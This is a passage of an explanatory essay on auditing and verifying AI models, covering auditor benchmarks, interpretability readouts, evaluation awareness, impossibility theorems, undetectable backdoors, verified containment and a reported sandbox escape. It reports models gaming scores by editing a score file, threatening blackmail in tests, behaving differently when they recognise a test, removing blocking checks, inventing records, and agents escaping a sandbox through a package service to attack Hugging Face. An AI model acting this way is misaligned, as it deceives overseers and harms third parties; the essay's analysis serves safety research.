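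The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Average success depended heavily on which tool the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
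| A helper model that sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many beginnings of replies for the target to complete | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's activations intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools get the target to write something other than an ordinary reply. A model may have learned to hide a behaviour when it answers as an assistant, but still reveal it when it continues a document or writes as the user. In one case, a target writing the user's messages kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies and found that it favoured Anthropic.

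The helper model made a big difference because the auditor used these techniques badly on its own. When it had to write the plain-text openings itself, in two-thirds of runs it never tried the technique, and its overall success was about the same as with chat alone.

The 58.0% probably overstates how well auditors would do against real faults. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Such a model may continue the text with material like its training documents, but a fault that arises by accident in training is unlikely to come with documents describing it. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

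A more capable auditor with more time might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely during training.

The auditors also misread good evidence. One target became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and auditors mistook this for sycophancy even though the Petri summaries described it directly. The summaries also distracted auditors from asking their own questions. Auditors with the summaries found a strong bias towards animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. The summaries did help auditors find a tendency to agree with users who were wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without.

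A developer's real audits also involve people. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor to examine five models. The pair identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sample is tiny, and an audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result is little evidence of whether such an audit would catch a model that tries to hide.

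### What the model's internals add

Sheshadri and colleagues got mixed results from tools that read or change a target's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Trying to make targets more honest did the most harm, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

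In July 2026, however, Anthropic described a case in which evidence from a model's internals changed the interpretation of an audit result. The audit used a scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened blackmail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, which looked like a clear improvement.

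The researchers examined Sonnet 4.5 with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A network processes text in layers, and the lens estimates which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the mathematics. Let h_ℓ,t be the activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text. The method measures how a small change in them would affect the final layer at that position and every later position t′, and averages the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

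J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The researchers read the activations h at that layer by multiplying them by J_ℓ and applying the network's last step, which turns the final layer into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are the readout. Averaging over many texts helps separate the model's general readiness to mention a concept from its use of that concept in a particular sentence.

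While Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, before it had written anything, the readout included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to such words and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the original good behaviour may have been partly due to the model knowing it was in a test. Without the lens, the researchers would have had a result that seemed to show Sonnet 4.5 doesn't blackmail people, when it is better evidence of what the model does when it can tell that a situation is staged.

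The experiment doesn't show how the unaltered model would behave in a real office. Switching off internal patterns may affect more than the model's ability to recognise a test.

The lens also contributed to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that contained the score. While it was writing the false values, the lens's readout included the word "manipulation". Anyone who read the model's actions could have seen the edit, but the lens added evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

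Examining a model's internals could help most when its output looks normal. Anthropic tried the lens on a model that wrote subtly sabotaged code because of how other researchers had trained it. Even on ordinary coding requests, the readout contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which didn't appear for an unmodified model. But Anthropic already knew this model was faulty. In an unfamiliar model, a word like "fake" could have an innocent cause, such as a request for made-up test data. The lens can also miss things, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a readout without worrying words doesn't prove that a model is free of faults.

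### When the model recognises the test

A model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is the main threat to an audit's validity. The developer wants to know how the model will behave when nobody is testing it, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

Sonnet 4.5 apparently behaved better in tests, as one would expect, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models can also behave worse in them. OpenAI found that models that show a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the evaluation itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that this depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that believes a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

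A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test result is a little too good. The tests still helped OpenAI compare models, because models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

The usual remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. In Petri 2.0, a classifier can check what the auditor is about to send and trigger a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include more specific names and places, and moved the opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. If a model had recognised the test in 40% of conversations, a 47.3% reduction would still leave 21%.

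Anthropic tuned these changes using cases in which the model wrote that it was in a test. It expected the model to recognize tests silently less often too, but had no concrete evidence of how much less. This matters because the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readout before the model had written anything.

Some clues that a model is being tested can't be removed without ruining the test. To find out whether a model will abuse secret information, the auditor has to give it secret information, which may itself seem suspicious. The auditor can make the opportunity to misbehave less obvious, but then a model may pass only because it didn't notice the opportunity. After the changes in Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had overlooked or ignored the opportunity.

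Developers can also use more of the real environment. Anthropic has given Petri's auditor a collection of real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to build scenarios from. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on to Petri 3.0 that runs the target inside software people use, such as Claude Code, with its real system prompt and tools. OpenAI has models continue real conversations from which it has removed identifying details. When the work involves tools, however, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment isn't real. OpenAI also warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise as a test an environment that seemed realistic to the last one, so developers have to keep checking.

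### How much a clean audit is worth

A clean audit is evidence of safety only to the extent that the auditor would have found a fault if there had been one. Suppose a developer believes there is a probability p that a model has a hidden fault, and the auditor finds such faults with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a fault is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

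If p is 10%, the results are:

| Share of such faults that the auditor finds | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 58.0% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If an auditor does as badly as the average for the hardest *AuditBench* models, a clean audit should hardly change the developer's mind. Even a 58.0% success rate cuts the risk of a hidden fault by only a little more than half.

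These figures are also optimistic because they leave out mistakes in checking the auditor's guesses. In *AuditBench*, the auditor makes ten guesses about every model, so it would also make ten about a model with no hidden faults. Somebody would have to check and reject all ten before clearing that model. Checking a specific guess is easier than thinking of it, as the evaluation builder's 88% suggests, but any mistakes would add misses and false alarms.

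Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because repeated runs, like similar monitors, tend to miss the same faults. Ten independent runs, each with a 22.2% chance of finding the fault, would all miss it only about 8% of the time. A new kind of tool can help much more than repetition. With chat alone, the auditor found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the models. When it could also use a second model that describes the target's activations in words, it found the same scepticism in 14 of 16 runs.

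Outside auditors can use such tools only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will publish its findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

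When an auditor finds something, its success rate matters much less, because people can examine the case directly. OpenAI's auditor agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company confirms the finding and builds a new test that it can run on other models.

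Nobody knows how many such faults the auditors missed. Success rates on planted faults are the best available guide, but they apply only if real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones. They would not apply to a fault designed so that no test could find it.

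## What do the impossibility arguments rule out?

Better tools might find a fault that today's auditors miss, but there are several mathematical arguments for limits that no tool could overcome. Most are mathematically sound, so the question is how far they apply to the verifiers people want to build.

### The containment theorem

The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It is based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can get this right in every case.

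Suppose a program called Halts could correctly determine whether any program stops on any given input. Somebody could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses Halts to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Halts outputs that it stops, and stops if Halts outputs that it runs forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

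Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that a perfect harm-checker can't exist either:

1. Suppose a program called Harm takes any program R and any input D, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Running T on I is only a calculation, so it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if that calculation ever stops, does something harmful.
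4. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I.
5. Asking Harm about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops on I. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or disproved it. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the new program is dangerous.

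A verifier can refuse to run a program that ends with a harmful instruction without first settling Goldbach's conjecture to find out whether the program would reach it. The theorem matters only if the verifier must also let every harmless program run. Alfonseca and colleagues build this requirement into their definition. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A sealed box that lets nothing out fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions, so the paper's title claims more than the theorem proves.

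The theorem also concerns a checker that works for every program, so it doesn't show that any particular AI system is impossible to check. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 machines with five states (programs of just ten instructions) would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case using several methods, and a proof assistant checked the proof. With six states, whether at least one machine stops depends on an unsolved problem similar to the Collatz conjecture. So people can often settle individual cases when no general method settles all of them, but even a tiny program can be too hard for them to analyze.

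### Rice's theorem

The same argument works for almost any behaviour, not only harm. If step 3 prints a password instead of doing harm, the same reasoning shows that no program can always determine whether another program will print the password.

Rice's theorem is the general form. It covers any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has it. The proof pairs a program that never produces any output with a second program, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. A new program runs program T on input I and, if T stops, behaves like the second program. Whether the new program has the property therefore depends on whether T stops on I.

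Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this makes it undecidable even whether a machine is superintelligent. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. That doesn't follow from undecidability alone, because a program can be unpredictable in some respects and completely predictable in others. For example, we don't know whether a program that prints the digits of π until it finds a million sevens in a row will ever stop, but we do know that it will never print a letter.

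Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or the instructions it contains. A verifier can check the text and draw conclusions about behaviour from it. For example, if neither a program nor anything it can call contains an instruction that sends data, the program never sends data. This check will reject some programs that never execute the send instruction they contain, but it won't pass a program that sends data.

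### What a verifier can give up

A verifier escapes Rice's theorem if it gives up any one of four things:

| What the verifier gives up | What it can do instead | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every safe program | Pass only programs it can prove safe | It rejects some safe programs |
| Handling every kind of program | Accept only programs written in a restricted form | Some useful programs don't fit the form |
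| Always being right | Judge from tests or other evidence | It lets some harmful programs through |
| Always giving an answer | Search for a counterexample until it finds one | It may search forever |

Proof-carrying code mostly fits the top row, and its packet filters also fit the second because they can jump only forwards.

Omohundro argues that the halting problem doesn't prevent people from verifying AI systems, because they don't need to verify arbitrary software and can design their systems to be verifiable. He and Tegmark expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. In their proposal, neural networks would do the learning, and AI tools would then translate what the networks had learned into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to be about as capable as a person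 before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs as a solution for superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, so it can't be kept within the limits that formal verification needs.

A system that can run any program may still be easy to verify in some respects. Suppose an AI can compute anything, but all of its output passes through a small filter that lets out only the digits 0 to 9. We can prove that the filter never outputs a letter without simulating the AI. The proof doesn't show that the digits are harmless, and they could encode dangerous instructions. But that problem comes from lacking a specification and a world model for harm, and solving the halting problem wouldn't fix it.

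The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could follow it from state to state until it stopped or repeated a state. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

In principle, if a finite system is safe, there is a proof that it is, because a list of every case would count as one. But a computer with only 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10^90 states, and the shortest proof could be too long for anyone to write down. A system might therefore be safe even though nobody will ever find the proof. In practice, finite machines are hard to verify because of the amount of work involved, not because of undecidability.

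### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose using only AI systems that are certain to stop. They assume that a judge already exists, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. The question is then whether the judge returns "true" for a model's output on every input.

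By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for every program whether the judge would accept all of its outputs. But an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications, and then stops. If the input has L bits, a verifier can decide the question by running the network on all 2^L inputs and passing each result to the judge. This is usually infeasible because there are far too many inputs to try.

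Melo and colleagues suggest the less demanding method of running the judge each time the model is used. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed output that the judge accepts. It is easy to prove that the combined system satisfies the judge whatever the model does. This method works much like a shield. The developer still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty in practice.

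The guarantee may not hold when the model becomes an agent. A language model stops because its developer limits the length of each answer, but an agent calls the model repeatedly and may do so forever. A judge that examines answers one at a time also doesn't assess their combined effect, and OpenAI's long-running model showed that a series of acceptable steps can add up to something unacceptable.

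Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the whole run. An agent limited to 1,000 calls of 10,000 tokens each can write at most 10 million tokens, and its run will end as long as its tools also stop. But if the agent could choose between two actions at each call, there would be about 10^301 possible runs. Melo and colleagues recommend designing systems so that the number of possibilities is closer to 2^80. Checking that many would take a million computers about 38 years if each checked a billion cases a second.

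They also suggest building the limit into the AI's goals. The AI would maximise

U = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. Continuing to run would then stop being worthwhile. But this works only if the AI really pursues U, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers intended is exactly what the verifier was supposed to find out. A counter in the surrounding software doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

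Melo and colleagues are clear that stopping doesn't make a system aligned. It makes alignment something that a program could in principle check.

### When the system changes itself

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this gains very little. Even for one fixed, finite system, checking can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that such problems are harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying a neural network.

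A developer might also want a guarantee that holds on every possible finite computer. Gumbau Mezquita applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Considering only finite machines therefore doesn't make universal claims decidable.

Both results concern the hardest cases. People have proved many particular claims about finite structures of every size, such as that a certain program correctly sorts lists of any length. Developers also usually need a guarantee only for the computers they use. Gumbau Mezquita's results still count against any plan that assumes a system can be checked just because it stops.

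The more important objection concerns systems that rewrite their own code. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version x of a system into the next version, Φ(x). A certificate for x shows that x is safe, but not that Φ(x) will be. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for a broad class of rules Φ that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide for every program x whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe.

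From this he concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. This conclusion is too strong. Suppose an AI can rewrite every part of itself except a filter that lets only digits through to its output. What it computes could keep changing forever, and the proof that it never outputs a letter would still hold, because the proof depends only on the filter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ in such ways avoids the theorem, but says it sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The size of that sacrifice depends on the property, since protecting a filter rules out few changes, while protecting "never gives harmful advice" might rule out most of them.

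The developer can also make the system pause after each change until a verifier has checked the new version. Otherwise it acts for a while without a valid certificate. If every check takes days and the system changes after every hour of running, it will spend most of its time paused, but no theorem rules out pausing.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so some system will always behave well there and badly elsewhere. This is true of tests but not of a verifier that reads code, because a finite piece of code can determine the behaviour on infinitely many inputs, as the digit filter does.

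### Can a system trust its successor?

An AI could prove that each new version of itself is safe before switching to it, instead of relying on a general algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a logical difficulty with this idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will take an action b only after proving in T that b is safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove in T:

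if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits when T can prove this. If T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T can already prove φ. So T can prove its own reliability only for statements it can already prove, where the guarantee isn't needed. If T could prove its reliability for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

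The AI can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each theory Tₖ₊₁ consist of Tₖ plus the assumption that whatever Tₖ proves is true. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Each successor also accepts fewer proofs than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

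Researchers have found partial answers:

- Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, replaced proof with probability. They showed that a system of probabilities can be almost completely accurate about itself, although not perfectly so. Their proof shows that such a system exists but doesn't provide a practical way to compute it.
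- Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, got a proof assistant to accept the step from "φ is provable" to "φ", by adding strong assumptions from set theory. Whoever uses the method has to accept those assumptions without proof.
- Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, described an algorithm that gradually learns which mathematical statements to believe and comes to trust its own later beliefs. It is far too slow to use.

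None of these is a working method for approving a new AI system. But the obstacle applies to an idealised AI that acts only on proofs, and today's systems don't choose their actions that way. People can also still use T to verify the successor if they assume that T is reliable, as mathematicians do whenever they accept a proof in T. The AI can't justify that assumption from within T.

### Who verifies the verifier?

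A related problem is whether the verifier itself can be trusted. Yampolskiy argues that a proof is no more trustworthy than whatever checked it. That checker could be faulty, so something has to check it too, and so on without end. Having a verifier check itself doesn't help, because the error that makes it unreliable could also make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy adds that the chain usually stops at a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify.

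This argument against complete certainty is hard to rebut, but it doesn't show that the doubt stays equally large at each step. Yampolskiy himself thinks that more checking can give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

The usual reply is to end the chain with a checker small enough for people to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. Its proofs can cover essentially all of mainstream mathematics, and a 300-line Python program can check them in time proportional to their length. In their proposal, an AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker.

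A programmer can read a 300-line checker in an afternoon, and other people can write their own versions and compare the results. Users still have to trust Python, the operating system and the chip. Experts can also overlook errors in a small checker, as the bugs in Lean's kernel show. But the remaining doubt is about a few things that many people can examine and that don't change when the AI being checked becomes more capable.

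People can't establish that a large AI model is a reliable monitor of other models by reading it. If the monitor has 100 billion parameters, reading one each second would take more than 3,000 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing about when it fails. A proof assistant's kernel only has to apply a short list of rules, but no such list exists for deciding whether an action looks suspicious, so the monitor's whole network belongs to the trusted base. Nor can people prove that the monitor is correct, because nobody can write an exact specification of "suspicious". They can test it or have another model audit it, but then they would have to check the auditor too.

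Gumbau Mezquita describes a dilemma for any plan to have one AI supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the AI it checks will have blind spots, while one strong enough to avoid them is as hard to verify as that AI. Adding a second supervisor to check the first raises the same problem for the second.

The dilemma applies to monitors that judge, but not to every verifier. The Metamath checker is far less capable than an AI that proves new theorems, yet it can check all of that AI's proofs because each proof is a certificate. So the regress can end at a small checker if the claim has a certificate. Otherwise, it ends with tests and human judgement.

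### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, start from what people assume about a system. An earlier version of their paper was about "safe, trusted" artificial general intelligence, but the later wording is closer to what they prove. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
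- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. The idea resembles the sentence "this system will never declare this sentence true". If the system declared the sentence true, the sentence would be false, so an accurate system will never do so. That makes the sentence true, and anyone who trusts the system can work this out. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this idea into a problem about whether a program always stops, and extend it to whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

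People have an advantage on this problem only because they assume that the system is accurate. If developers add that assumption to the system, or train it on the problem it couldn't solve, they get a new system, and there is a similar problem that the new system can't solve. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is generally superior.

The result also has a time-limited version, which doesn't assume unlimited time. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that doesn't stop within T steps, and anyone who trusts the system can give a short proof of this. But the system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. If T is a trillion, that person can settle the question in a few lines of reasoning, while the system needs almost a trillion steps to answer it.

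Allowing some error doesn't remove the limit either. Suppose the system always finishes, and any probability it gives only has to be within 0.25 of the truth. There is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system must always decline to answer about it.

These results limit verification less than they may seem to. A system that sometimes says "don't know" but is always right when it answers is a sound but incomplete verifier, which Rice's theorem already led people to expect. Failing to solve one problem is enough to make it less than "human-level" under the definition, even if it outperforms every person on all the others. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that problems that require a system to reason about itself may become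 more common as AI systems become more general.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

A result from cryptography bears more directly on the worry that an auditor could examine a model thoroughly and still miss a fault. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a model so that only a person with a secret key can trigger it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in a classifier so well that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs would find it. "Efficient" is a technical term that in practice covers any test people could feasibly run.

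"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for certain simple kinds of network, even an inspector who has the complete network and its training data can't efficiently distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result applies to finite networks that always halt, so using only halting systems doesn't avoid the problem.

The result also limits proof tools. The person with the key can change the classifier's answer by altering an input very slightly, so a sound verifier must never certify a backdoored model as robust. If an efficient verifier regularly certified honest models, it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved no efficient method can do. So for these kinds of network, an efficient sound verifier must also reject almost all honest models, including any that are robust.

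The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. These assumptions are unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. Nobody has shown the stronger result for large language models. It also concerns a fault planted on purpose, so it doesn't imply that faults arising by accident in training are equally well hidden.

If the developer could have planted such a backdoor, a clean audit gives the buyer no evidence about whether it did. In the formula for a clean audit, the chance of finding the fault is practically zero, so a 10% suspicion stays at 10%. Other defences may still work. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues, shows that for some simple tasks a user can remove the effect of a backdoor without finding out whether there was one. A buyer could also ask for evidence about how the developer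 trained the model. That evidence would have to include the source of the random numbers used in training, because in the stronger result the dishonest developer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with those numbers.

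## Would verification stop an AI that tried to escape?

A developer who can't rule out a hidden fault in a model can still run the model in a container where it could do little damage. The developer then has to verify that the container will hold no matter what the model tries.

An AI system escapes from control when it acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can't promptly stop it or reverse what it has done. Escape doesn't have to be its goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were trying to score better on a test.

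### Four conditions

A verifier can prevent an escape only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It covers the route the AI takes. A filter on web traffic does nothing about data that leaves by email.
2. It acts before the harm. If an alarm goes off after the AI has copied a customer database, the security team can limit the damage but can't undo the copying.
3. The AI can't alter it, or the records it reads.
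4. Someone or something responds to its verdict.

Even a monitor that never missed anything would therefore not prevent an escape if it ran on the wrong machines, or if the person it alerted let the work continue. A program that blocks forbidden actions by itself, such as a shield, acts in time without anyone having to respond. A monitor that runs alongside the AI needs a fast response from people or from software that can stop the run.

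### What verified isolation proves

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. It was among the verified components that, according to Ammann, withstood expert attacks on real systems. The seL4 project lists what its developers have proved:

- The kernel's code, written in the language C, does only what the specification allows.
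- The machine code that runs on the processor does only what the C code does.
- A kernel that obeys the specification enforces isolation. Without permission, a program can't change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets.
- A start-up program sets the permissions exactly as a written description requires.

The first three proofs form a chain. If the machine code does only what the C code does, and the C code does only what the specification allows, then the isolation proved for the specification also holds for the machine code. Not every type of processor and configuration has all of these proofs.

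Suppose an AI runs in one compartment, the software that controls the network card runs in another, and the AI has no permission to write to that software's memory. No program the AI writes can change that memory, however capable the AI is. The kernel can block a forbidden action without determining whether it would be harmful, so the containment theorem doesn't rule out this protection.

The project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs leave out, and in unverified configurations. The developers counted these defects themselves, but the pattern is what one would expect if the proofs work.

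The proofs rely mainly on Isabelle, one of the proof assistants in which people have found soundness bugs. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers advise anyone worried about the proofs to worry about the assumptions instead. The first four rows of the table give their main assumptions, and the last three add things that matter when the program to be contained is an AI:

| Outside the proof | What could go wrong |
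|---|---|
| Hardware | A faulty or modified chip behaves differently from the model of it |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Faulty control software for such a device lets it overwrite the kernel |
| Low-level code | There is a bug in the 340 or so lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel |
| Timing | A program reveals a secret through how long its operations take |
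| Configuration | Somebody gives the AI a permission it shouldn't have |
| Connected services | A service that the AI is allowed to use has a flaw |
| People | Somebody ignores an alarm or lets the AI out |

Further work can shorten this list. The original paper, Klein (2009), also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct. On some processors, the developers no longer need that assumption because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output.

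Connected services are harder to deal with. Suppose the AI can request software packages from an internal service that can download them from the internet. The AI has no permission to use the internet, and the kernel enforces this perfectly. But if a flaw in the service lets the AI misuse the service's connection, the AI can escape without breaking any rule the kernel enforces.

A simple program can detect this kind of route by mapping which components can send data to which others, then checking whether any chain of connections leads from the AI to the internet. If there is no such chain, the kernel is enough to keep the AI offline, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. If a chain goes through the package service, containment also depends on that service, which is probably a large program that nobody has verified. The developer could copy the packages in beforehand and remove the service's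 internet connection, but then the AI couldn't get any others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this, so that it could measure their full ability. It ran the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no direct access to the internet but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

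According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, which they describe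 as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so agents that already had an answer gained nothing by continuing.

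OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, which began on July 11, and two more signs of trouble after it:

| Date | What people or software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to an evaluation | The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary |
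| July 5 | After the package service failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
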